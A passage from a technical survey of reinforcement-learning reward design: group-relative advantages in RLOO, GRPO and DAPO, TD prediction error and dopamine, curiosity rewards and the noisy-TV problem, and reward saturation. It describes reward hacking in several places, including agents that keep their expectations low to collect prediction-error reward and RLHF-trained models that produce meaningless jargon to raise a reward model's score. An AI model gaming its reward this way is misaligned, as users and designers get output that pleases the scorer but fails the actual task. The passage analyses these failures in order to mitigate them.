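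They recommend RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), which Kool and colleagues proposed in 2019. RLOO samples several answers to a prompt and compares each answer's score with the average score of the others. It beat PPO on every combination of model and dataset they tried. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) also describes RLOO as a way to reduce noise without keeping a critic in memory. However, the model has to generate more answers per prompt.

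### Three formulas for the advantage

*DeepSeekMath* introduced a close relative, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), and *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) simplified it into Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"). Suppose a group of G answers has rewards R₁ to R_G, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The advantage of answer i is then

$$A_i^{\text{RLOO}} = R_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i} R_j \qquad A_i^{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{R_i-\mu}{\sigma} \qquad A_i^{\text{Dr. GRPO}} = R_i-\mu$$

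Every token in an answer gets the same advantage. For eight answers to a maths problem, with a reward of 1 if right and 0 if wrong, the formulas give the following.

| Right answers | Advantage of | RLOO | Dr. GRPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | A right answer | 1.000 | 0.875 | 2.646 |
| | A wrong answer | −0.143 | −0.125 | −0.378 |
| 4 of 8 | A right answer | 0.571 | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| | A wrong answer | −0.571 | −0.500 | −1.000 |
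| 7 of 8 | A right answer | 0.143 | 0.125 | 0.378 |
| | A wrong answer | −1.000 | −0.875 | −2.646 |

RLOO leaves an answer's own score out of its baseline, so the baseline doesn't depend on the answer and doesn't change the average update. Dr. GRPO includes the answer's own score in the mean it subtracts. Bay and Yearick (2026) show in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that, for a group of G answers, this makes the Dr. GRPO advantage (G − 1)/G times the RLOO advantage, or seven eighths here. A slightly higher learning rate makes up the difference.

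GRPO's division by σ has a larger effect. If k of the G answers are right, σ is √(k(G − k))/G. Bay and Yearick prove that the group's update always points from the wrong answers towards the right ones, and that it is scaled by σ under GRPO and by σ² under Dr. GRPO. In a group of eight with one, four or seven right answers, the multipliers are 0.33, 0.50 and 0.33 under GRPO and 0.11, 0.25 and 0.11 under Dr. GRPO. A group with one right answer therefore has about two thirds of the weight of an evenly split group under GRPO, and less than half under Dr. GRPO.

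The original GRPO also divides each answer's update by its length. A wrong answer with an advantage of −1 therefore gets a penalty of 0.01 per token if it is 100 tokens long, but only 0.001 if it is 1,000 tokens long. Dr. GRPO drops this division too. When a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters was trained on maths problems with GRPO, its answers kept getting longer even after gains in reward had slowed. Training with Dr. GRPO limited this growth and made wrong answers much shorter.

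### When every answer gets the same score

If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every score equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The model then learns nothing from that group, even though generating the answers took computing time.

If the model solves a prompt with probability p, a group of G answers is uniform (all correct or all incorrect) with probability pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ. For groups of eight, this is less than 1% when p is 50%, but 66% when p is 5%. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to about 216,000 maths problems, using Llama 3.1 8B's recorded success rate over 64 attempts at each. They estimated that 44% of groups would be uniform with groups of eight, and 17% even with groups of 64.

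This problem can prevent a model from starting to learn. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, Hou (2026) used a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model that at first solved only 0.08% of a set of grade-school maths problems. At that rate, about 40 of the 6,400 groups in a full training run would have contained a right answer. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised the success rate to 18.3% and made about 80% of groups useful for training.

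*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, addresses this with *dynamic sampling*. Uniform groups add nothing to a batch, so they make its average update smaller and noisier, and they become more common as the model masters its training problems. DAPO discards them and draws more prompts until the batch contains only mixed groups.

A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored 30 on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition when trained with plain GRPO. Other changes, such as a gentler treatment of overlong answers, raised the score to 42, and adding dynamic sampling raised it to 50. The team added the changes one after another, so the gain from dynamic sampling might have been different in another order. DAPO still divides by σ, so these results don't show whether that division helps.

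*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) warns that dynamic sampling needs more computation because the model generates more answers. But the DAPO team say that a batch often has to wait for its longest answers anyway, and that their model reached the same accuracy sooner with dynamic sampling.

### What dividing by the standard deviation optimises

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which policy is best overall, but GRPO's multiplier, 1/σ, can, because it differs between prompts and changes as the model improves.

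In a very large group, Dr. GRPO's average update for a prompt approaches ∇p, the gradient of the success rate. The standard deviation approaches √(p(1 − p)), so GRPO's average update approaches

$$\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla\big(2\arcsin\sqrt{p}\,\big)$$

Dr. GRPO therefore performs gradient ascent on the average success rate, while GRPO performs it on the average of 2 arcsin √p, where p is the success rate on a given prompt. Bay and Yearick credit this result to Thrampoulidis and colleagues.

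The arcsine curve is steepest at the ends, so one more percentage point of success counts for more than twice as much at 5% or 95% as at 50%. Suppose a model solves problem X 1% of the time and problem Y 50% of the time, and an update can either raise X to 4% or raise Y to 55%. Improving Y adds more to the average success rate, but improving X adds 0.20 to the arcsine objective while improving Y adds only 0.10, so GRPO favours X.

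Both objectives are highest when the model solves every problem. The choice between them matters when training stops before that point, or when getting better at one problem makes the model worse at another.

GRPO gives very easy and very hard problems more weight than Dr. GRPO does. Under both methods, though, groups split evenly between right and wrong answers have the largest multiplier, and very hard prompts often give no signal at all. On the problems with recorded success rates, Bay and Yearick calculate that GRPO with very large groups would devote 24.7% of its total update to problems with success rates below 10% or above 90%, compared with 13.9% for Dr. GRPO. In a simulation with groups of eight, the shares were much closer, at 17.0% and 14.3%.

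In that simulation, each of 6,000 prompts had a single parameter of its own. After 150 steps, the average success rate on the hardest quarter of prompts had risen to 99% with GRPO and 88% with Dr. GRPO. Part of this gap may come from step size, since GRPO's steps are at least twice as large at the same learning rate. The choice of objective also matters most when improving on one prompt can harm another, which could not happen here because the prompts shared no parameters.

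*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* treats the extra weight as a bias to remove. Bay and Yearick see it as a choice that might help a model progress on hard problems. Their view seems fairer, provided the designer knows that GRPO is no longer maximising the plain success rate.

### Are the remaining advantages biased?

Discarding uniform groups can also make the baseline too high. If a model solves a prompt 5% of the time, about two thirds of its groups of eight answers are all wrong and get discarded. Every remaining group has at least one right answer, so the average success rate in those groups is about 15%.

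Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* that advantages in mixed groups are too low on average for prompts with a success rate below 50% and too high for those above 50%. Here is the effect for groups of eight, using Dr. GRPO's formula.

| Success rate | Answer | Advantage with the true success rate as baseline | Average advantage in mixed groups |
|---|---|---|---|
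| 5% | Right | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| 5% | Wrong | −0.05 | −0.15 |
| 95% | Right | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 95% | Wrong | −0.95 | −0.83 |

GRPO gives too little credit to right answers on hard prompts and too small a penalty to wrong answers on easy ones. When a prompt's success rate is below 1/G, every mixed group gives right answers too little credit, because the group's mean reward is at least 1/G. Dividing by σ doesn't correct this. With the true mean and standard deviation, a right answer to the hard prompt would have a normalised advantage of 4.36, but GRPO can give it at most 2.65 in a group of eight.

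Yang and colleagues correct for this by giving more weight to hard prompts and less to easy ones, based on a running estimate of the model's ability. They report that this improved GRPO and several variants on five mathematics benchmarks. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) also gives hard prompts larger advantages, and combines this with dynamic sampling.

Under Dr. GRPO, the expected update still points towards a higher average success rate despite the bias. Yang and colleagues note that the baseline is unbiased when uniform groups are included. Those groups contribute nothing to the update, so replacing them with freshly drawn prompts multiplies the whole batch's expected update by a single factor without changing its direction.

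The direction would change if the trainer resampled the same prompt until it produced a mixed group. The prompt with a 5% success rate would then count about three times as much. The gains that Yang and colleagues report may therefore come from extra attention to hard prompts rather than from removing an error.

### When answers affect one another's rewards

In the cases discussed so far, each answer's score depended only on that answer. But reinforcement learning tends to make a model's answers more alike, so some designers add a bonus for differing from the rest of the group. Each answer then affects the scores of the other answers in its group, which in turn affect the baseline it is compared with.

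*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two answers, each of quality 0.8. A bonus raises both rewards to 2.4 if the answers differ and leaves them at 0.8 if they are identical. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward, so all the advantages are zero in both cases and the bonus has no effect.

In general, an answer y has an expected reward of its own, own(y), and its groupmates have an expected total reward, ext(y), which may depend on y. The average update is proportional to

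$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,(\text{own}(y) + \alpha\,\text{ext}(y))\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\,\big]$$

α should be 1 if the goal is to raise the group's average reward. REINFORCE with a baseline from outside the group has an α of 0. For RLOO and Dr. GRPO (the version without division by σ, which Gao and colleagues call "GRPO"), α is −1/(G − 1), so an answer gains credit by lowering its groupmates' rewards. Gao and colleagues compare this to a zero-sum tournament. Although the subtraction is in the learning rule, the model still gains from keeping the reference low, as the heating robot did when the subtraction was in its objective.

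When each answer earns a bonus for its average distance to the other answers in its group, it adds as much to their bonuses in total as to its own. The correct update counts both. GRPO counts the answer's own bonus but subtracts 1/(G − 1) of its effect on the others, where G is the group size. This gives the bonus none of its correct weight in groups of two, a third in groups of four and three sevenths in groups of eight. The share never exceeds half, even in very large groups.

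The same error changes the final policy. Suppose a survey has three options, chosen by 50%, 30% and 20% of the public, and a model should answer in those proportions. Each answer's reward is twice the fraction of the public that chose it, minus the fraction of the other answers in its group that match it. Gao and colleagues' formulas give these final policies.

| Training method | Option A | Option B | Option C |
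|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, groups of 2 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| GRPO, groups of 4 | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | 72% | 26% | 2% |
| REINFORCE | 67% | 27% | 7% |
| Team-GRPO | 50% | 30% | 20% |

The proposed correction, Team-GRPO, credits an answer with the change in the group's average reward when that answer joins the group, multiplied by the group size. This is a difference reward, like those used for teams of robots, and its reference does not depend on the answer being graded. When a group has only two answers, removing one leaves no pair to compare, so the method estimates the reference from the other answer and the rest of the batch.

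Gao and colleagues first tested the formulas on Qwen3.5-9B, using prompts with four options of different quality and a bonus for variety. All 12 runs for which the formulas gave an exact prediction ended very close to it. When GRPO compared answers in groups of two, the trained model chose the best option every time, no matter how large the bonus was.

They then trained the model to answer real survey questions in the same proportions as people in a given country. On unseen questions, the untrained model's squared error was 0.20. GRPO with groups of two raised it to 0.49 because the model converged on the majority answer. With groups of eight, GRPO ended at 0.18. REINFORCE reached 0.13, and Team-GRPO reached about 0.08 at every group size.

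A third test used open-ended requests and a reward for quality multiplied by variety. Before training, an average of 4.3 of the model's ten answers were distinct. After training with groups of two, the average fell to 2.7 with GRPO and rose to 4.6 with Team-GRPO. When asked for a random prime number between 1 and 50, the GRPO model gave 23 in seven of ten attempts. However, GRPO's first answer was better, scoring 9.0 for quality against 8.5 for Team-GRPO.

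Increasing the bonus can sometimes repair GRPO. If the bonus depends only on how different two answers are, tripling it in groups of four makes the average update correct. No bonus size works in groups of two, and none corrects a reward that multiplies quality by variety, whatever the group size. These experiments used a single nine-billion-parameter model, but the formulas apply to any model. The problem doesn't arise with ordinary right-or-wrong marks, where one answer doesn't affect another's score.

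### How much do the variants differ in practice?

Hou compared the standard GRPO with four variants on the grade-school maths problems, using groups of eight answers, 80 training steps and two runs per variant. The variants were Dr. GRPO, one that replaced only the division by length, one that reinforced only above-average answers, and one that divided by the group's mean instead of its standard deviation. Their average accuracy ranged from 49.7% to 53.7%, and Dr. GRPO scored highest. Hou concludes that the differences are within the noise between runs.

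That conclusion is a little too strong. Two runs of the same variant differed by at most 1.8 points, while the highest and lowest variant averages were 4 points apart. Training raised accuracy from about 42% by roughly 7 to 11 points, depending on the variant. With two runs each, it is hard to tell whether the differences between variants are due to the methods or chance.

Given these results, a dramatic difference between the methods is unlikely with a small model, a short run and right-or-wrong marks. But the experiment was poorly suited to detecting some effects. Answers averaged only slightly over 100 tokens, so dividing by length mattered less than it would for long chains of reasoning. Differences in how the methods weight hard and easy problems may also take more than 80 steps to build up. The experiment didn't test the tournament effect, because no answer's score depended on the others.

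### The best of eight bad answers

Comparing answers only with one another discards information about how good they are. Suppose a reward model scores eight answers from 0 to 10.

| Scores | Dr. GRPO advantage of the best answer | GRPO advantage of the best answer |
|---|---|---|
| Seven 1s and a 2 | 0.875 | 2.65 |
| Seven 8s and a 9 | 0.875 | 2.65 |
| Seven 1s and a 1.01 | 0.009 | 2.65 |
| Seven 1s and a 9 | 7 | 2.65 |

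Both methods reinforce the best of eight bad answers as strongly as the best of eight good ones. For a single prompt, this need not stop the model from learning the best policy in the long run, because that policy depends only on the differences between rewards. If a better answer appears in a later group, Dr. GRPO gives it a larger advantage. GRPO also discards the size of the differences, so an excellent answer among bad ones has no more influence than one that is only slightly better.

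The absolute level of reward, which is lost in a group comparison, sometimes had little meaning anyway. Reward models usually learn from people's choices between answers to the same prompt, which cannot reveal that level. *DeepSeekMath* gives this comparative training as a reason why group-relative advantages suit reward models. An automatic checker's scores, however, are meaningful on their own. If it fails all eight answers, that is clear evidence of poor performance, but the group comparison does not push the model away from those answers.

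Random marking errors can also make a wrong answer look like the best of its group. Hou flipped 10% of the marks during training, and at that rate a group of eight wrong answers has a 57% chance of containing at least one marked right. In two runs, accuracy still rose by 91% and 106% of the usual gain, probably because random errors favour different answers each time and largely cancel out. When the reward checked only the format of an answer, the error was systematic, and accuracy rose by just 30% and 16% of the usual gain, although about 97% of answers ended up in the required format.

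A trainer can penalize a group of eight wrong answers only by comparing them with a reference from outside the group. With a fixed reference of 0.5, each wrong answer would have an advantage of −0.5, and the model would shift probability towards answers it had not tried. Bay and Yearick mention a method that uses a constant in this way. The drawback is that on easy prompts every right answer would have an advantage of +0.5, so training would keep reinforcing whichever right answers the model happened to give, much as a low baseline made the bandit learners commit too early.

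## Can prediction error itself be the reward?

When answers are graded against one another, the reference level comes from other attempts. An agent can also produce its own reference by forecasting what will happen. The difference between the outcome and the forecast is the prediction error. The learning rule uses this error to correct the forecast, while the agent keeps working for the original reward. If the error itself is the reward, the agent can end up seeking out noise or benefiting from low expectations. Some researchers therefore reward the decrease in prediction error, which works better but is difficult to measure.

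### Prediction error as a teaching signal

Suppose a bell rings at unpredictable moments, and a reward of 10 follows each ring. A TD learner with a learning rate of 0.5 initially assigns the bell a value of zero. For simplicity, there is no discounting and the value of waiting between rings stays at zero. Each trial produces one TD error when the bell rings and another when the reward arrives.

| Trial | Value of the bell | TD error at the bell | TD error at the reward |
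|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 8.75 | 8.75 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 9.375 | 9.375 | 0.625 |

As the prediction improves, the error at the reward shrinks and a positive error grows at the bell. If the reward does not arrive on the sixth trial, the error is about −9.7. In a full model, waiting would also gain some value, so each moment without a ring would produce a small negative error, balancing the positive errors at the bell.

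When rewards are random, individual prediction errors persist, but their average approaches zero. If the reward follows only half of the rings, the bell's value settles around 5, and errors of +5 and −5 continue indefinitely.

### Do dopamine neurons carry this signal?

Dopamine neurons in the midbrain follow much the same pattern as the table. *Timing and expectation of reward* describes the classic finding. At first the neurons respond to an unexpected reward, but after training they respond instead to the cue that predicts it. If the reward doesn't come, they pause shortly after the time it was due. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague interpreted this pattern as a TD error.

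Other findings support their reading. According to *Reward and value coding by dopamine neurons in non-human primates*, an animal learns from a cue that comes just before a reward only if the reward is unexpected, as an error-driven learning rule would predict. *Updating dopamine reward signals* reports that monkeys' dopamine responses closely matched the TD error throughout a task with several steps.

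Negative errors are harder to read from dopamine neurons. Niv, Duff and Dayan (*Dopamine, uncertainty and TD learning*, 2005) point out that these cells fire so slowly at rest that they have little room to slow down. If an error of −5 showed up as only −1, equal numbers of +5 and −5 errors would average +2 in a recording instead of 0. Niv and colleagues used this asymmetry to explain why average activity climbs before an uncertain reward, which other researchers had taken for a signal of uncertainty.

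A recent mouse experiment presents a bigger challenge. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, trained thirsty mice to expect sugar water after a tone. Mice with 60 seconds between trials took an average of 94 trials to learn, while those with 600 seconds took 8.8. Dopamine responses to the tone appeared after 36 trials in the first group and 3.6 in the second. The total training time was about the same in both groups.

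A TD learner with a fixed learning rate would need the same number of trials in each group. A learning rate that grew in proportion to the time between rewards would fit the data, but standard TD theory doesn't explain why the rate would grow this way. Burke and colleagues prefer a retrospective model, in which each reward triggers a search for the cues that preceded it. *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* favours the same model, because dopamine activity ramped up towards a reward only when the gaps between trials were short.

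The question is still open. Qian and colleagues found that extra rewards weaken a learned cue more if they arrive without a cue of their own, and took this as evidence for prediction error. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* replies that the animals may have treated the different cues as equivalent, which would also explain the result. *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* keeps the TD interpretation but argues that dopamine also drives the animal's response directly. TD learning works in software whichever account of the brain is right.

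### An agent that works for pleasant surprises

What would happen if an agent tried to maximise its TD errors? Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, supply most of the theory needed to answer this. They define an agent's happiness at each step as its TD error, $\delta_t$, calculated from the agent's own value estimates, $\hat V$. They leave aside whether any agent consciously feels this happiness. (Broekens makes a similar proposal in *A Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning Theory of Emotion* (2018), with joy as a positive TD error and distress as a negative one.)

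In one of their examples, an airline passenger gets a free drink just before she hears that the engines have failed. The drink is better than she expected, but her future now looks much worse, so overall she is unhappy. A passenger who had expected a crash from the start would be pleased about the drink, so happiness can come from pessimism as well as from luck.

Daswani and Leike prove that an agent with correct values has an expected happiness of zero under every policy, because good and bad luck average out. Happiness is therefore useless as an objective for such an agent, since every policy scores the same.

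The result is different if the estimates stay frozen while the policy changes. The TD error is then the reward plus potential-based shaping, with $\hat V$ as the potential, so in a continuing task the best policy is the same as under the original reward. But if the estimates change as the agent learns, the discounted sum of its TD errors is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \delta_t = G_0 - \hat V_0(s_0) - \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma^t \big[\hat V_t(s_t) - \hat V_{t-1}(s_t)\big]$$

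where $\hat V_t$ is the estimate in use at step t. The final sum deducts points whenever the agent raises its estimate for the state it has just reached, and adds points whenever it lowers that estimate. The subtraction has moved from the learning rule into the objective, so the agent gains by keeping its expectations low.

An agent rewarded for prediction error that could set its own expectations would have no reason to stop lowering them. Suppose the original rewards range from 0 to 10 and γ is 0.9. If every value estimate is fixed at −100, each TD error equals the original reward plus 10, so the agent gets 10 per step even when the original reward is zero. At −1,000, it would get 100. Daswani and Leike note that such an agent would not act sensibly, because its estimates give it no way to tell good actions from bad ones.

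Milder pessimism can reduce even the total TD error that the agent is rewarded for. Suppose an agent can stay where it is for a reward of 0, or lose 1 point by moving to a place that gives 2 points per step from then on. An agent that initially values moving slightly less than staying stays put, and its TD errors are zero forever. An agent that initially values moving slightly more than staying moves, with an error of about −1 and then one of about 2. With γ at 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.1, the positive errors shrink by 5% per step and add up to about 40. With a learning rate of 0.01, they would add up to about 400, so an agent can also collect more reward by learning slowly.

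Rewarding only positive errors makes the problem worse. A coin toss that yields 10 or 0 has an expected value of 5, so half of the tosses produce an error of +5, and positive errors average 2.5 per toss. A sure reward of 7 produces no error once the agent expects it. The agent would therefore choose the gamble worth 5 over the sure 7. The bicycle rode in circles for a similar reason, because its designers rewarded gains and ignored losses.

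Daswani and Leike also compared their definition with happiness ratings from 17,658 people who played a gambling game on their phones. Its average correlation with the ratings was 0.56, against 0.59 for a model that used only the rewards. Daswani and Leike call the result inconclusive. The game's expected reward was close to zero, which made the two models hard to tell apart.

### Curiosity and the noisy television

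Curiosity rewards use errors in predicting observations instead of rewards. In the version that Schmidhuber proposed in 1991, the agent learns a *world model*, which predicts the next state $\hat s_{t+1}$ from the current state and action. The agent then earns

$$r^{\text{curious}}_t = \lVert \hat s_{t+1} - s_{t+1} \rVert$$

Designers usually add a multiple of the prediction error to the task reward. The agent can then learn from its first step, even in a maze where the only task reward is at the exit. Once it can predict what it will observe in a corridor, it no longer gets the added reward there and moves on.

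In 2017, Deepak Pathak and colleagues developed an influential version that measures prediction error in learned features that capture what the agent can control, so that irrelevant detail counts for less. A large-scale study by Yuri Burda and colleagues then compared several ways of choosing the features. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) summarises these methods as surprisingly effective in deterministic environments but prone to fail in random ones.

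The standard example of failure is a television that shows random static. The agent can never predict the next picture, so it keeps getting reward for watching and may keep watching forever.

An agent can keep being surprised when it has nothing left to learn, as two coins show. Surprise is measured here in bits, and an outcome with a probability of one half carries 1 bit. The first coin has the same face on both sides, but the agent doesn't know which face. Its first toss carries 1 bit of surprise and later tosses carry none. The second is an ordinary fair coin, which carries 1 bit on every toss even though the agent learns nothing from it. Elmoznino and colleagues prove that, for a model that updates its beliefs correctly, expected surprise is the information gained about the environment plus the randomness that would remain if the agent knew the environment perfectly. Learning doesn't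 reduce that remaining randomness.

### Rewarding progress instead of error

The usual remedy is to subtract a reference level from the prediction error. Suppose the error in a learnable corridor starts at 8 and halves with each visit, while the error at the television averages 5.

| Reward | Corridor, first four visits | Corridor, total | Television, each visit | Television, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
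| Prediction error | 8, 4, 2, 1 | 16 | 5 | No limit |
| Fall in error after learning | 4, 2, 1, 0.5 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Error above what no learning can remove | 8, 4, 2, 1 | 16 | 0 | 0 |

When the falls in error are added up, the intermediate values cancel, as they do with potential differences, so the total is 8 however slowly the model learns. A slower learner would have a larger total error above the irreducible level.

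Later in 1991, Schmidhuber proposed rewarding the fall in prediction error. The simple version measures this fall only on the step the agent has just taken, by comparing the error before and after one update. If the model forgets the corridor while the agent explores elsewhere, the agent receives no penalty at the time, and it can earn the reward again by relearning the corridor.

**Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM).** *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) rewards the improvement from one version of the world model to the next. A second network, trained on recent errors, predicts the previous version's error on a given observation and action. The reward is the logarithm of that predicted error minus the logarithm of the current model's actual error. At the television, old and new errors are about the same on average, so the reward averages roughly zero. Because the reward uses logarithms,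 halving a tiny error gives the same reward as halving a large one.

Hou and colleagues call this reward a monotone indicator of information gain, but their theorem is weaker. It shows that, under certain assumptions, the reward is at least proportional to the information gain, and that each is zero when the other is.

An agent using LPM explored a three-room maze with 2,176 reachable states, in ten runs with no task reward. With a wall of flickering pixels in the middle room, it visited 1,434 states. When it saw a random photograph each time it stood idle, it visited 1,340. In both cases, it visited more states than agents using the other methods compared. Without noise, it visited about 1,269 states, slightly fewer than the 1,276 visited by an agent rewarded for distance from remembered states.

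In a second task, a car had to explore different positions and speeds. The noisy version added an action that froze the car and replaced its observations with random numbers. For four of the methods, the table shows the share of possible states each one visited, averaged over five runs.

| Method | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error in learned features (Pathak) | 90.9% | 12.8% |
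| Disagreement among several world models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| LPM | 76.5% | 67.0% |

Pathak's method did very well only without noise. LPM's results fell the least when noise was added, but they had a standard deviation of 14.6 points in the noisy version, so its lead over the disagreement method is uncertain. Without noise, LPM explored less than several other methods. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very rare rewards, LPM reached a meaningful score within 20 million steps, while the other methods needed at least 40 million.

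*Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) starts from a reward for reducing the world model's error across every step the agent has taken so far, so forgetting an old step lowers the reward. Computing this would require re-testing the model on its whole history after each update. Without discounting, however, most of the terms cancel, leaving for each step the error when the agent took it minus the error on that same step at the end of training.

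The final error isn't known in advance, so a second network, the critic, estimates it. After each update to the world model, the critic learns to predict the error that remains. The agent's reward is the error before the update minus the critic's estimate. Judging how hard something is to predict is easier than predicting it, so the critic can be useful early. In the experiment below, its estimate for the noisy cells came within 5% of the true level after 400 of 35,000 steps.

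The experiment used a grid of 900 cells. Half of the cells always showed the same pattern of 200 black or white pixels, and the other half showed new random pixels on every visit. The table gives the world model's final error on the learnable half, averaged over five runs.

| What the agent was rewarded for | Final error |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| Visiting rarely seen cells | 5.59 |
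| Fall in error after one update | 2.94 |
| Nothing (random moves) | 2.35 |
| Random network distillation on the agent's position | 2.22 |
| Error above the critic's estimate | 1.86 |
| Error above the true noise level | 1.74 |

A model that predicted one half for every pixel would have an error of 7.07, so the agent rewarded for prediction error had learned almost nothing about the predictable cells. The agent rewarded for the simple fall in error did worse than the random agent, probably because one noisy comparison is a poor measure of progress. Random movement was a strong baseline here because the grid had no walls, so a wandering agent easily reached the learnable half. The agent with the critic spent 71% of its last 5,000 steps there, compared with 43% for the random agent.

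Bhaskara and Wang point out that the critic can correct an estimate that is too low. The agent keeps returning to the noisy cell because it still yields reward, and each visit gives the critic more data. An estimate that is too high may last longer, because the agent has little reason to return. The critic also learns what this particular world model fails to predict, so a weak model could make a learnable pattern look like noise. The grid was too simple to show how much this matters, and the comparison didn't include LPM.

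### Why a model that learns from its input cannot easily measure progress

Both methods have to keep retraining a world model. A large sequence model seems to offer a way that takes less computation, because it can learn a pattern from examples in its input while its weights stay fixed, which is called *in-context learning*. Elmoznino and colleagues asked whether such a model's prediction errors could be used to reward learning progress.

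Learning progress measures how much better a model predicts an outcome after learning from it than before. The model's original prediction provides the "before" measurement. For the "after" measurement, the model must predict the same step again with the outcome as part of its evidence. But an in-context learner predicts only what comes next in its input, so once the outcome is in the input, its next prediction is about a later step.

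Elmoznino and colleagues prove that no reward computed from a finite number of the model's predictions equals the true information gain, on average, in every environment whose steps are random and depend on earlier ones. The best practical substitute they found measures how much worse the model predicts everything that follows an observation when that observation is hidden from it. But this measure also rewards observations that only reveal the current situation. For example, seeing rain now helps to predict rain in a minute, but it teaches the agent little about how weather works.

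That distortion disappears when each outcome depends only on the latest action and a fixed set of unknown rules. In the code-breaking game Mastermind, the reply depends only on the current guess and the secret code. The researchers can therefore enter the same guess again and calculate how probable the same reply is, which gives the missing half of the comparison. In ordinary Mastermind, rewards for surprise and for progress both worked well. When one colour in each game produced random replies, the agent rewarded for surprise did worse than random guessing, while the agents rewarded for progress still did well.

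A language model can be rewarded for failing to predict its own output or for failing to predict its environment. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) criticises "curiosity" bonuses that reward a model for writing answers it finds improbable. A model can earn such a bonus by varying its wording, without learning anything about the world. The paper contrasts these bonuses with WorldLLM, which writes hypotheses about its environment, tests them and revises them. Plain prediction error was the best reward for WorldLLM, and a version based on learning progress did worse because progress was hard to estimate.

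## Does a reward that saturates prevent over-optimisation?

A curious agent can watch a noisy television forever because its total reward has no limit. A designer can instead make a reward *saturate*, so that it stops growing, or grows more and more slowly, as the agent scores higher. This is meant to prevent over-optimisation, where an agent pushes the specified reward so high that the result the designer wanted gets worse. Saturation weakens the incentive to go to extremes, but it also reduces the difference in reward between good and excellent results. An agent may also collect the limited reward and never learn its task, even when the task would give more reward.

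### Clipping each reward

The simplest way to make a reward saturate is to clip each reward as it arrives. When DeepMind trained the DQN agent on Atari games in the 2010s, it counted every positive reward as 1 and every negative reward as −1. The games' scores have very different scales, and clipping let DeepMind use the same learning rate for all of them.

However, clipping can remove the differences in value between rewards. In Ms. Pac-Man, a dot is worth 10 points and a ghost is worth 200 to 1,600, but after clipping they all earn 1. Suppose an agent can either catch a ghost worth 1,600 points or eat twenty dots in the same time. The dots earn twenty times as much clipped reward as the ghost but only an eighth of the points. The agent's training reward can therefore rise while its game score falls.

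Clipping also limits each reward but not the return, so an agent can still accumulate a large return by repeating a small exploit. If it earns 1 at every step, its discounted return approaches 100 at a γ of 0.99, and without discounting its return grows without limit.

### Squashing a reward model's score

A language model usually gets one score per answer, so limiting that score also limits the return. The score often comes from a reward model, which only estimates quality and is least reliable for answers unlike those in its training data. A language model that keeps raising its score will tend to produce such answers. This is a form of *reward hacking*, which means scoring highly on the specified reward while failing at what the designer wanted.

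*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao et al., 2025) gives two examples from models trained on the raw score. One model, asked for slides about computer chips in aerospace, strung technical terms together into largely meaningless text. Another, asked to compare the price of a Caribbean trip with one to Las Vegas, praised Caribbean beaches at length and gave no prices.

Their remedy, Preference as Reward (PAR), compares the answer's score r with the score $r_{\text{ref}}$ of a reference answer to the same prompt. It then passes the difference through a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1:

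$$r_{\text{PAR}} = \sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r-r_{\text{ref}})}}$$

| Lead over the reference answer | PAR reward | Gain from one more point |
|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.231 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.150 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.072 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.011 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.002 |

The reference answers come from a frozen copy of the model saved before reinforcement learning. At the start of training, the model's answers score about the same as these, so the lead is near zero, where the curve is steepest and the model learns fastest. The curve flattens as the lead grows. The PAR reward is also the reward model's estimate of the probability that a person would prefer the new answer to the reference answer.

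The objective subtracts the reference, but the model can't lower the reference because the copy that produces it is frozen. Subtraction alone would therefore leave the best policy unchanged. With the sigmoid, the reference matters more because it determines whether answers fall on the steep part of the curve or a flat part.

### How much of the pull remains

Suppose a good answer scores 3 points above the reference and a string of jargon scores 12 points above it, because the reward model overrates jargon. The jargon's raw score is 9 points higher than the good answer's, but its PAR reward is only 0.05 higher. The jargon still ranks first, so if the objective contained nothing else, the best policy would be to write jargon.

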